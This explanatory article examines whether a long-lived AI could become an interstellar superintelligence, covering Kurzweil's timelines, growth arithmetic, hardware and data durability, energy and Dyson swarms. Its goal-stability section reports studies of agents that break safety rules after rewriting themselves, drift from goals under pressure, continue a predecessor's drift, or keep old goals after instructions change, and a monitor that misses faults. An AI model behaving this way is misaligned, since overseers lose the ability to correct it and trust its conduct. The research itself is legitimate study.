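# Could a long-lived AI become an interstellar superintelligence, and what would limit it?

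## What the scenario claims and what it assumes

An interstellar superintelligence is a hypothetical artificial mind with working parts around more than one star. A superintelligence is a system that far outperforms the best humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. The idea of an interstellar one appears in science fiction and futurist writing. Physicists are also interested, mostly in the limits on such a mind, such as how much energy a star gives off, how fast a signal travels, and how much computing a kilogram of matter could do.

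In rough outline, the scenario is that an AI runs for two hundred years or more, improving its own design, using more and more matter and energy for computing, and sending hardware to other stars. The distant hardware stays in contact, so it remains part of the same mind. Eventually the AI perceives and thinks on a scale beyond any human measure.

The scenario claims that the machine persists, that it spreads while remaining one mind, and that its perception and thought exceed every measure. Some of these claims could be true and others false. A machine could run for two centuries in one building. Probes could settle a thousand stars and then have no further contact with each other. A mind might outgrow every test people can devise without ever leaving Earth. The growth of computing power, the evidence enthusiasts cite most, is relevant to how much such a machine could calculate but has little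 bearing on whether it would last or remain one mind.

### Distances and delays

Astronomers measure distances inside the solar system in astronomical units (AU). One AU is the average distance from the Earth to the Sun, about 150 million km, which light covers in 8.3 minutes. Neptune orbits at about 30 AU, a little over four hours from the Sun at light speed. For distances between stars, they usually use the light-year, which is the distance light travels in a year, about 9.46 trillion km or 63,000 AU. The nearest star beyond the Sun is about 4.25 light-years away.

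Two more terms describe the links between distant machines. Latency is the delay between sending a signal and its arrival. Bandwidth is the number of bits a link carries per second. (Radio engineers also use the word for a signal's frequency range, which is a different quantity.) Better equipment can raise bandwidth, but latency has a floor that no equipment lowers, so long as nothing outruns light:

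latency ≥ distance ÷ speed of light

A signal takes at least 4.25 years to reach the nearest star, so a question sent today would get an answer in 8.5 years at the earliest, regardless of the link's bandwidth.

### Where the idea comes from

An early version is fiction. In Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937), whole worlds and later whole galaxies join by telepathy into single minds.

The British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In *Robot* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec expected the robots of the 2040s to learn our skills and share our values, and he saw them as our heirs, calling them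 "children of our minds". The American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil quotes both men in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his 2005 book, which is online at The Kurzweil Library.

Robert Bradbury, a computer scientist, proposed a design for the hardware. It starts with a Dyson swarm, a large number of solar collectors that orbit a star and capture most of its light. The collectors give off waste heat, so Bradbury proposed adding more shells outside the first, each running on the heat from the shell inside it. Kurzweil recounts in *The Singularity Is Near* that Bradbury named the design a "Matrioshka brain", after the Russian nesting dolls.

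### Kurzweil's version of 2002

Kurzweil gave dates for this scenario, most clearly in his talk *The Intelligent Universe* (Kurzweil, 2002), which the website Edge published in November 2002.

Kurzweil began from what he calls the law of accelerating returns: each generation of technology helps to build the next, so capability grows exponentially. He estimated that all human brains together perform about 10^26 calculations per second, a number that hardly changes. Machines in 2002 performed millions of times fewer, but he expected them to catch up in the 2020s. After that, he expected their computing to grow inward, by using ever finer structures of matter (first molecules, then perhaps things smaller than atoms), and outward, by using more matter. He thought inward growth would become harder below the scale of molecules, so growth would turn outward.

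On that basis he expected intelligence to come close to saturating the matter and energy in and around the solar system within about 200 years, "sometime in the 22nd century", and only then to leave for the stars. He said the spread would be slow if light speed is a true barrier and space has no shortcuts. If there is a way round the barrier, he expected intelligence to fill the whole universe within 300 years. He had wormholes in mind but stressed that this was a conjecture. He set quantum entanglement aside because it transmits only randomness.

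So on Kurzweil's timetable, the interstellar journey begins around the two-hundredth year. His figure of 300 years for reaching the universe is conditional, and without the condition his talk gives no date for reaching anything outside the solar system.

Kurzweil also applied this reasoning to other civilizations. If a civilization needs only a few centuries to get from mechanical calculators to filling its region of space, then any civilization ahead of ours is probably ahead by millions of years, and we should be able to see what it has built. Because nobody has seen anything of the kind, he inferred that we are in the lead and that the search for extraterrestrial intelligence will fail. We would also see nothing if such expansion were far harder than he supposed.

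### The arithmetic

The 300-year figure comes from one multiplication. Kurzweil took computing capacity to grow by a factor of at least 1,000 every decade, which is about one doubling a year (2^10 = 1,024). Three hundred years contain 30 decades:

(10^3)^30 = 10^90

He then compared this with an estimate by the physicist Seth Lloyd that the roughly 10^80 particles in the universe represent about 10^90 bits. He concluded that capacity multiplied by 10^90 would exceed what the universe can hold.

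The comparison is loose because it sets a growth factor of 10^90 against 10^90 bits. This looseness works against Kurzweil. If we start from his figure of roughly 10^20 calculations per second for the machines of 2002, and treat calculations per second as bits, as his comparison in effect does, reaching 10^90 requires growth by a factor of only 10^70. At his rate, that would take about 233 years.

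His date for the solar system passes a similar check. Twenty decades of growth at the same rate would multiply computing speed by 10^60, taking machines from 10^20 to 10^80 calculations per second. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil calculated a crude upper bound for the solar system by multiplying its mass, about 2 × 10^30 kg, by a theoretical maximum of 10^50 calculations per second per kilogram. That also comes to about 10^80, so the two dates are consistent if the rate holds.

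Kurzweil's forecast depends on extrapolating past growth in computing. By his account, the price-performance of computing (how much calculation a given sum of money buys) doubled every three years at the start of the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and in under a year by 2002. He assumed the latest and fastest rate would continue for about three times as long as the whole historical record. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, objects that exponential growth is unsustainable in practice, and *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* similarly complains that he cherry-picked technologies that fit his law and left out many that don't.

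In the argument, physics sets two limits, one on how much information a given amount of matter can hold and one on speed. Neither supports the growth rate. The proposed way around light speed is conjecture rather than extrapolation or established physics, and the last step depends entirely on it. Computing capacity needs matter to run on, and projecting growth does not supply that matter. Even at light speed, the AI could get only 300 light-years from home in 300 years.

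### Whether the dates have moved

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil moved these dates earlier. Computing would reach the limits of the solar system early in the twenty-second century and saturate the universe "well before the end" of it, again provided that light speed is no obstacle. The dates changed because he assumed faster growth. In 2002 he had used a constant factor of 1,000 per decade, which he called conservative, but in the book he let the growth rate itself increase. That gave him 10^60 calculations per second for a thousand dollars by 2100, and so 10^69 for a trillion dollars' worth of machines, which is within the solar system's capacity.

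The book also states more frankly that if light speed is an immutable barrier and no usable wormholes exist, saturating the universe would take billions of years and be limited to the part that light can reach. Kurzweil wrote that he would bet on our finding a way around the barrier and using it within a couple of hundred years, but he labelled this speculation. In the questions and answers published with the book, he was more confident about the solar system, where he expected computing to reach its limits "within this century".

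Kurzweil's next book on the subject, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), keeps 2029 as the date for a machine that converses indistinguishably from a person and 2045 for the Singularity, his name for the point at which people merge with AI and multiply their intelligence millions of times. He describes the spread through the universe as the last of six epochs but does not date it there. Smith's review of the book, also titled *The Singularity is Nearer*, reports the year 2200 for this spread, with the usual proviso about light speed. That date is second-hand, though it agrees with what Kurzweil wrote in 2005. Kurzweil stood by 2045 in a June 2024 interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), and described computing as still very far from its ultimate limit.

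| Statement | Solar system near its limit | Universe, given a way round light speed | Universe, with light speed as a hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2002 talk | Within 200 years | Within 300 years | Slow; no date |
| Kurzweil, 2005 book | Early 22nd century | Well before 2200 | Billions of years, and only in part |
| Kurzweil, questions and answers on the 2005 book | Within the 21st century | Within a couple of centuries | No date |
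| Smith, on the 2024 book | No date | By 2200 | No date |

The figures in Kurzweil's 2024 book imply that cheaper computing alone would not keep his earlier schedule. He writes there that price-performance doubles about every sixteen months and that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005. Doubling every sixteen months makes 7.5 doublings a decade, a factor of about 180. At that pace, a factor of 10^90 takes about 400 years. The 2002 figure could still be right because it was for total capacity, which the world can also increase by spending more on machines each year.

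### What has to be true

Kurzweil's forecast differs slightly from the scenario of a single long-lived AI. He describes "our" intelligence, a civilization of people merged with their machines, and a civilization can last for centuries while every machine in it gets replaced. In 2002 he left open whether the outcome would be one being or many. The single-AI scenario is more demanding because it requires one machine mind to last and stay whole.

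The scenario holds only if all seven of the following assumptions are true. Even if each had an 80 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all seven being true would be about 21 per cent. They are actually connected (a machine with more energy can travel more easily, for instance), so this figure is an illustration rather than an estimate.

1. Endurance. The machine, or an unbroken chain of repairs and replacements, works for two centuries and has the same goals at the end as at the start.

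2. Growth. Energy and hardware go on multiplying until the machine has a large part of the solar system's resources at its disposal.

3. Travel. Hardware reaches other stars in working order and soon enough to matter. Kurzweil's 2005 proposal was swarms of many trillions of self-replicating robots, each a few thousandths of a millimetre across. They would fly at close to light speed and build copies of themselves from carbon and other elements on arrival.

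4. Signalling. The parts can exchange enough data across light-years. Kurzweil had the new colonies receive much of their knowledge this way, by transmission from home, though he allowed that the robots might carry it with them.

5. Unity. Parts with years of latency between them still make up one mind and not a family of separate ones. In *The Six Epochs* Kurzweil writes that a million machines can join together, become one and separate again, but he attaches no distances to the claim.

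6. Useful returns to size. More hardware has to bring sharper perception and better reasoning. Kurzweil's totals count calculations per second, and how many discoveries a given number of calculations buys is a separate matter.

7. A motive to spread. In his 2002 talk Kurzweil took the wish for "ever-greater horizons" to be part of the nature of intelligence. A year later, in an interview, Kurzweil (2003), in *The technology of universal intelligence*, said of saturating our area of the universe with intelligence that "you could say that's an end in itself". A machine with other ends might have no reason to leave.

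## Keeping a machine running for two centuries with the same goals

An AI that lasts two hundred years needs working hardware, intact data and unchanged goals, and it can lose any one of these while keeping the others. Its data could be fully preserved but useless because no machine can run it, or the AI could still work perfectly but now pursue something its builders never wanted.

### Hardware

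Big AI systems often break down. In its 2024 report on the Llama 3 language models, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computing in AI. That is about one every three hours, and Meta attributed about 78 per cent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The average is roughly one interruption per processor every six years, but this is not a processor's lifespan because an interruption doesn't always mean a dead chip.

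Spacecraft electronics can last much longer. NASA launched the two Voyager probes in 1977, and both were still sending data more than 45 years later. Their computers are simple and slow, they carry spare units, and engineers on Earth maintain them. In 2024, after a memory chip failed on Voyager 1, engineers moved the affected software to other parts of the memory. The power supply also limits how long the probes can run, because it uses heat from plutonium-238, half of which decays every 87.7 years. After 200 years, about a fifth of the heat would remain. Electronic computers have existed for only about eighty years, so nobody has seen one run for two centuries.

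If a constant fraction λ of chips fails each year, the share of the original chips still working after t years is:

share surviving = e^(−λt)

If chips fail at a constant rate of λ = 0.1 per year, a round number chosen for illustration, the share of original chips still working after 200 years is e^(−20), or about two in a billion. A machine with 100,000 chips would need 10,000 new ones every year and two million over the whole period, enough to rebuild it twenty times. Better chips would reduce the number of replacements, but the machine would still end up with very few of its original parts.

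To run for two centuries, an AI needs a supply of replacement parts. Chip factories need purified silicon, chemicals, precision optics and a lot of electricity, all of which have their own suppliers. An AI that buys its parts from people can last only as long as they keep selling them. To last without them, it would have to run the mines, factories and power stations itself, and redesign any parts it could no longer make.

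A probe far from home has to bring or build all of this. Andreas Hein, who directs the Initiative for Interstellar Studies, and the novelist Stephen Baxter expect advanced probes to manufacture replacements for broken components on board, according to the spaceflight website Centauri Dreams, which describes their paper. A machine that copies itself completely would need "highly sophisticated manufacturing capabilities", and they call the remaining engineering challenges considerable. They suggest reaching full self-replication in stages, with mining and manufacturing methods that suit many kinds of component. Centauri Dreams also quotes Robert Bradbury, the designer of the Matrioshka brain, who thought that only "pure information" could have enough redundancy to tolerate the hazards of space.

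### Stored information

Digital information can outlast the hardware that stores it, because a computer can copy it exactly onto new hardware. The copies also decay, but a machine can repair them by keeping several, comparing them at intervals and overwriting any that differ from the majority.

Suppose each copy of a bit has a probability p = 0.001 of going wrong in a given year, the faults are independent, and the machine compares and repairs its copies once a year. A single copy with no repair has about an 18 per cent chance of going wrong at some point in 200 years. With three copies, the majority is wrong only if at least two fail in the same year, and there are three possible pairs:

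3 × p² ≈ 3 × 10^-6 per year, or about 6 × 10^-4 over 200 years

With nine copies, at least five must fail in the same year, and there are 126 ways of choosing five copies out of nine:

126 × p^5 ≈ 1.26 × 10^-13 per year, or about 2.5 × 10^-11 over 200 years

A language model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes up about 10^13 bits. The table also gives the average number of bits a model of this size would lose.

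| Copies | Chance of losing a given bit in 200 years | Bits lost out of 10^13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, never repaired | 0.18 | 1.8 trillion |
| 3 | 6 × 10^-4 | 6 billion |
| 9 | 2.5 × 10^-11 | 250 |
| 13 | 3.4 × 10^-16 | 0.003 |

A computer can do better with a checksum, a short number calculated from the data that almost always stops matching if the data change. The checksum shows which copies are damaged, and one good copy is enough to restore the rest. With three copies, this reduces the risk per bit to about 2 × 10^-7.

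All these figures assume that the copies fail independently. Let c be the yearly probability of a single event that ruins most of the copies together:

chance of loss over 200 years ≈ 200 × (yearly chance from independent faults + c)

If such an event happens on average once in 100,000 years, c is 10^-5 and the chance of loss is about 0.002. That is 80 million times the figure for nine copies, and adding more copies hardly reduces it. The event could be a bug in the software that all the copies run, a design fault in a chip they all use, or an attack by someone with access to the whole system. The program that compares and repairs the copies is a particular danger because a fault in it can spread to every copy. Builders can lower c by using different hardware and separately written software, and by keeping some copies offline. They cannot easily estimate c, because it includes the risk from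 bugs nobody has found.

Voting also protects whatever most copies contain. If the AI rewrites its goals in every copy at once, the repair program will preserve the new goals just as it preserved the old ones.

### The case that goals could last

*AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) makes the most ambitious argument that goals could survive. Lock-in means that a state of affairs has become close to permanent. The paper argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed specifications of many different values perfectly. It also argues that institutions built on AGI could, with high probability, competently pursue those values for millions and plausibly trillions of years, far longer than the two centuries considered here.

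The argument is that software can store a complex set of values digitally, error correction can keep the stored version exact, and copies in many places can protect it against local disasters. AGI systems can then act on those values. Human institutions, by contrast, have to pass their aims to new people every generation. A worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by an intelligent actor could still interrupt this arrangement.

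This claim is about what builders could achieve if they set out to do it, and doesn't guarantee that an AI that merely happens to run for a long time will keep its goals. The argument is easiest to accept for a machine whose goals sit in a separate file that the rest of the system reads but never alters. Present language models are not built that way. An operator can store a model's written instructions exactly, but much of its behaviour comes from training and is spread across its parameters. Storing all the parameters would preserve that behaviour, but it would also leave the model ignorant of everything that happened afterwards, and the interstellar scenario requires a machine that keeps improving.

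### What learning does to behaviour

Experiments on agents (language models that use tools and act over many steps) give some idea of what happens when a system changes itself. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents as personal assistants for a fictional user whose files held emails, calendars, health records and bank details. After practice tasks, the agents received feedback and could rewrite their standing instructions, memory procedures or tools, but not their parameters. The researchers then stopped the rewriting, gave the agents new tasks with safety rules, and compared each agent with a copy that had never changed itself.

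The self-modified agents broke the rules in 316 of 720 tests (43.9 per cent), and the twins in none. The difference is partly due to how the tests were chosen, because the researchers had searched for tasks on which the twin stayed safe and the modified agent did not. Across all the task versions that the search produced, the modified agents failed in 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 per cent) and the twins in 833 (24 per cent). This comparison is fairer, though the search still favoured tasks that led to failures. The changes were mostly useful in the situations where the agents made them. One agent, for instance, ended up with a tool that removed private details only on request, when it should have done so by default.

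The timing of such changes varies. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports that attacks on agents in a simulated household succeeded much more often after the first rounds of learning, even though the agents' memories came only from harmless tasks. Safety kept declining in runs of more than 800 steps. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), by contrast, an agent's safety held steady as its memory built up, then collapsed at round 60. The sudden collapse is more worrying for a machine meant to run for centuries, because a long record of good behaviour would have given no warning of it.

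None of these agents was designed to protect its goals, and the tests measured safe conduct, which is only part of a goal. Someone who accepts the lock-in argument could answer that the builders should keep an unchanged copy of the original AI and have it inspect the one that learns. Das and colleagues built a rough version of such an inspector by training a monitor to read the agents' written reasoning. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It did worst when the agents had changed their tools, since the fault could be in the tool and leave no trace in the reasoning. The error-correction argument holds only if checking whether two systems have the same goals is about as reliable as checking whether two bits match, which computers do with almost no error. Current checks on goals are far less reliable.

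### Pressure and new situations

A goal can also give way while the system itself stays fixed. Researchers call this goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its original objective over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, designed the experiment that later researchers built on. They told an agent to manage a simulated share portfolio with a single aim, such as minimising carbon emissions, and then sent it news and emails that favoured a competing aim, such as profit. No message directly ordered a change. The score compared the share of the budget that went into suitable stocks with and without the pressure:

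goal drift = suitable share without pressure − suitable share under pressure

If the share fell from 80 to 60 per cent, the drift was 0.2. The researchers ran four models from 2024 with 20 random variations each. When the instructions only stated that the goal was profit, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. When the researchers told the agent to pursue profit alone and ignore emissions, drift fell sharply.

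In a harder version, the agent pursued a temporary goal before returning to its main one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet held its main goal almost perfectly after 64. To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced only the agent's own replies with random strings, drift grew with the number of those replies. They concluded that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though they call this evidence only suggestive. A machine that had run for two centuries would have a great deal of earlier behaviour to copy.

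Agents also drift more readily in some directions than in others. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule and 12 programming tasks. They planted comments in the code that argued against the rule, and ran each setting ten times. When the rule favoured speed and the comments argued for security, GPT-5 mini went from no violations to violations in every run by the ninth task. Claude Haiku 4.5 never broke the rule in that setting, and Grok Code Fast 1 broke it in only one run. When the rule favoured security and the comments argued for speed, there was little drift. GPT-5 mini seems to have moved away from its written instruction and towards values it had acquired in training. Anyone who wants an AI to keep the same goals therefore has to decide whether that means its written instructions or its trained values.

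Newer models stay on task during long jobs when nothing conflicts with the goal. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) had agents build video games from scratch, in runs that took hours and around a thousand calls to the model. A reviewing language model sampled their actions and judged whether each still served the task. For the three models it checked (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3), it judged that 96 to 100 per cent of the sampled actions did. On the largest tasks, Kimi K3's score was lowest in the first quarter of the run, at 84.5 per cent, and then recovered, whereas gradual forgetting would have made it fall as the run went on.

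In the same runs, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its original plan fell from 100 to 91.4 per cent towards the end of large tasks. Most of the departures still served the goal, so Bai and colleagues count them as adaptation. They could judge this because a person had written down what the game should be. However, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that current testing lacks a criterion for goal drift, and that telling drift apart from acceptable adaptation remains an open problem.

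Over two centuries, it would get harder to say what counts as keeping the same goals. Suppose an AI is instructed to protect everyone on Earth, and a hundred years later a million people live on Mars. Even if the instruction is perfectly preserved, it doesn't specify what the AI should do about them. The builders could store the whole original AI, restart it and ask what it would have wanted. But it would have to learn a hundred years of history before it could give a sensible answer, and learning that history would make it slightly different from the system they stored.

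### Trusting successors

An AI that improves its own design will eventually replace itself with a different system. If each replacement preserves the goals with probability q, independently of the others, the goals survive n replacements with probability q^n. With one replacement a year and q = 0.99, the chance that they survive 200 years is about 13 per cent. Raising that chance to 90 per cent would require a failure rate of no more than about one replacement in 1,900. Replacing the system less often also helps, since one replacement every ten years at q = 0.99 gives 82 per cent. Checking each successor against the original helps too, provided the check works.

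In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested something close to a handover. They first repeated the share-trading experiment with newer models, using ten random variations, and found almost no drift over 30 steps. Then they had the same models continue for ten more steps from the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently corrected the drift.

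Another experiment changed the agent's goal partway through a run by editing its instructions. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once. So a system can keep a goal for the wrong reason, by failing to follow new instructions, and such a system is hard to correct.

This is a limited model of succession, because the new agent inherited a record of past actions and did not design or train its replacement. But the result shows that a system can hold its goal well when it starts afresh and lose it after taking over from a worse system, so testing each successor alone would not be enough. Copies at different stars would also diverge from each other.

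### How long AI systems work unaided

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes a widely used measure of how long a job an AI can do without help. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains the calculation. METR runs each model about eight times on every task, times people doing the same tasks, and fits a curve of this form, where T is the human time and a and b are numbers that fit the model's results:

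probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(b·log T − a))

The horizon is the task length T at which the probability of success is one half. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons.

The 16 hours are how long the job takes a person, not how long an agent runs. A fast agent might finish it in one hour, and a web server can run for years on jobs that each take a fraction of a second. The game-building agents of Bai and colleagues typically ran for between 2.6 and 7.9 hours, but that running time has no direct bearing on their horizon.

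Two centuries of human work, at 2,000 hours a year, come to 400,000 hours. That is 25,000 times as long as 16 hours:

log₂(400,000 ÷ 16) ≈ 14.6 doublings

METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. If that continued, 14.6 doublings would take about three and a half years. Earlier work found a doubling every seven months since 2019, and at that rate they would take eight and a half years.

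This extrapolation proves little because it starts from a lower bound at the edge of what METR can measure and extends the trend far beyond any task in the test. The tasks are software work, so even a perfect score would not show that a machine could replace its own chips or keep its goals through a redesign. METR also needs human completion times for comparison, and nobody has spent 400,000 hours on one task.

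The 50 per cent success rate also matters. If failures came at a constant rate throughout a task, a system with a 16-hour horizon would have a 99 per cent chance of success only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less. On the same assumption, a 99 per cent chance of completing 400,000 hours of work would require a 50 per cent horizon of about 28 million hours. That is about 21 doublings from 16 hours. Steady doubling reaches almost any target in a small number of steps, but it is uncertain whether the doubling will continue.

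## How much energy and how many stars two centuries allow

A machine that lasts two centuries can use the time to grow, and most of the energy it could reach is close to home. Humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts (W), while the Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 W. The gap is about 44 doublings:

log₂(3.8 × 10^26 ÷ 2 × 10^13) ≈ 44

For humanity's energy use to match the Sun's total output in 200 years, it would have to double every 4.5 years, or grow about 16.5 per cent a year. At 2 per cent a year, it would take about 1,500 years.

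Only the first 13 or so doublings could happen on Earth. They would raise energy use to the 1.7 × 10^17 W of sunlight that reaches the planet, and the waste heat would make Earth uninhabitable before then. The other 31 would have to happen in space.

### Growth on Earth

The world economy has never sustained growth of 16.5 per cent a year, but some researchers expect AI to make it grow much faster than that. In *The Industrial Explosion*, a note for the research organisation Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which they guess could bring a one-off increase in physical output of about tenfold. Then robots run factories that build more robots and factories, so output compounds. Finally, the machines shrink, because smaller machines can copy themselves faster.

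They estimate the early speed of the robot stage in two ways. US manufacturing produces about half as much value in a year as its buildings and machines are worth, so if all its output went into new buildings and machines, their total value would double in about two years. They expect better management by AI to cut this to a year or less. The second estimate starts with a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. Robots multiplying that fast would soon need new factories, which take longer to build. After several adjustments, this estimate also comes to about a year.

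Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up from there, because robots get cheaper as more are built. They cite fruit flies, which have brains and can double their numbers in days, as evidence that complex machines could eventually double that fast too. They call their work a rough research note and warn that any equipment that gets cheaper slowly could hold back the rest.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, finds a similar speed from more detailed data. He used 2017 US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to calculate how fast the whole economy could grow if robots did all the work and it reinvested everything it made. Output would double about once a year, or closer to every two years without fossil fuels. Growth would start more slowly, since the first doubling of electricity generation would take about four years. In *The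 AI Industrial Explosion, Part 3*, he allows for cheaper, shorter-lived equipment and the best production methods of past decades, and his central estimate of the doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

Chip-making may be harder to speed up. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by a writer who has spent more than three years deploying AI in chip factories, considers an AI that does all office work at ten times human speed and has humanoid robots. It forecasts that chip output would grow by 8.4 to 9.1 per cent a year over the next two to three years, instead of 7 per cent, and output of the most advanced chips by 16.8 to 18.2 per cent, instead of 14 per cent. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* also suspected that advanced chips would be the main bottleneck, but thought they were unlikely to prevent fairly fast growth.

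Even the sceptical forecast for growth in advanced chips is slightly above the 16.5 per cent that the two-century schedule needs. The scenario therefore requires all of industry to grow about as fast as one of today's fastest-growing branches for 200 years, but it doesn't require an industrial explosion.

Critics also point to scarce raw materials and to jobs that machines can't do. Binder replies that mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so even large increases in its cost would slow growth very little. He adds that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. But that is only about four doublings, so machines would have to take over the remaining tasks soon afterwards. His tables also describe an economy with air, water, roads and two centuries of existing industry, none of which a factory in space would have.

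### Taking Mercury apart

For growth in space, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, propose turning the planet Mercury into a Dyson swarm. (The six hours are how long the Sun would need to supply the energy for launching small probes to every galaxy they could reach.) The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, which receives about 9.2 × 10^9 W of sunlight. They make the following assumptions:

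- A third of the energy is usable.
- A tenth of the usable energy throws material off the planet, at about nine million joules per kilogram.
- Half the material is suitable for solar collectors, which weigh 3.92 kg per square metre.
- Turning the material into collectors and placing them in orbit takes five years.

These assumptions are enough to work out how fast the swarm grows at first:

material launched = 9.2 × 10^9 × 1/3 × 1/10 ÷ (9 × 10^6) ≈ 34 kg per second

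material launched in five years ≈ 5.4 × 10^9 kg

new collectors = 5.4 × 10^9 ÷ 2 ÷ 3.92 ≈ 690 million square metres, or nearly 700 square kilometres

So each square kilometre of collectors gathers enough energy in five years to build nearly 700 more, and six rounds are enough to surround the Sun. In Armstrong and Sandberg's own calculation, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, with most of the planet removed in the last four years. They argue that the details matter little, because any such feedback loop will complete the work in a few rounds.

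The calculation covers energy and processing time but not machinery. The mines, refineries and launchers would also have to multiply nearly 700-fold every five years, or double about every six months. That rate is within Binder's faster range for a fully automated economy on Earth, but nobody has yet run even one fully automated factory in space.

Heat is another problem. Late in the process, a large part of the Sun's power arrives at one small planet, and most of it turns into heat that the surface must radiate away. The blogger thequantummilkman, in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, calculates that the Sun's full output would heat Mercury to about 97,000 kelvin (K). The most heat-resistant material known melts at around 4,000 K, and Mercury's own rock and metal melt at around 2,000 K. A surface of area A and temperature T can radiate at most:

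power = 5.67 × 10^-8 × A × T^4

This limits how much power the builders can use, and so how fast they can lift Mercury's material against its gravity. Lifting all of it takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules (J). The table assumes that half the energy lifts material and half becomes heat. The last column applies the same method to collectors of 10 grams per square metre, which would require removing only about 0.25 per cent of Mercury.

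| Surface temperature | Heat Mercury can radiate | Time to lift the whole planet | Time to lift enough for 10 g/m² collectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | 4.2 × 10^18 W | 14,000 years | 58 years |
| 2,000 K | 6.7 × 10^19 W | 850 years | 3.6 years |
| 3,000 K | 3.4 × 10^20 W | 170 years | 8 months |
| 4,000 K | 1.1 × 10^21 W | 53 years | 3 months |

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that only a tenth of the energy is used for lifting. If all the rest became heat, these times would be nine times longer, and the original plan would take more than 450 years even at 4,000 K. With the thin collectors, it would take about 32 years at 2,000 K. Whether a Dyson swarm could be built within two centuries therefore depends heavily on how light the collectors can be.

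With thin collectors, builders could also leave Mercury alone and, as thequantummilkman suggests, mine asteroids, which are spread out and so lose heat more easily. A swarm of collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun, at 10 grams per square metre, would weigh about 4 × 10^20 kg, less than a fifth of the mass of the asteroid belt. But according to *Dyson Spheres* (2020), sunlight would blow away a swarm at or below about 0.8 grams per square metre unless the design dealt with the pressure.

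Once built, the swarm also needs constant steering. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculates how soon its parts would start to collide if their orbits were random. For a thick shell of collectors:

collision time ≈ orbital period ÷ (2π × fraction of the sky covered)

A complete swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun would have a collision time of about two months. Fragments from each crash would cause more crashes, and Lacki estimates that this chain reaction, once started, could destroy the swarm in a couple of days. *Dust to Dust* (2026) likewise concludes that a full swarm with random orbits would immediately destroy itself if nobody steered it. Armstrong and Sandberg do not consider collisions a major difficulty, because good orbit designs exist and the collectors have plenty of energy for small corrections. Their argument is reasonable for a working swarm, but a software fault that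 disabled the steering everywhere could destroy the whole swarm, and spare collectors would only add to the debris.

### Computers in orbit so far

The first AI hardware in orbit is tiny by comparison, and all of it came from Earth. In November 2025 the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, a chip used in AI data centres. A month later, Starcloud reported that it had used the chip to train one small language model and run another.

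Google also announced a design, Project Suncatcher, in November 2025. In its example, 81 satellites fly within a kilometre of a central point, at an altitude of 650 km, in an orbit that keeps their solar panels in almost constant sunlight. The satellites would carry AI chips connected by laser links. In a radiation test, the chips' memory began to show errors only after nearly three times the dose Google expected over a five-year mission. Google thought launch prices might fall below $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s. At that price, launching such a data centre would cost roughly as much as the energy for one on the ground. Google planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027.

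In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. When it took over the AI company xAI the next month, it described launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, with 100 kilowatts of computing power per tonne. That would add 10^11 W each year, about half a per cent of humanity's present energy use. The power added in a year would have to double 52 times to match the Sun's output. The number of satellites made on Earth can grow only as fast as factories and rockets on Earth allow, whereas the feedback in the Mercury plan starts when factories in space begin to build more factories.

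### How far a probe can go and still report back

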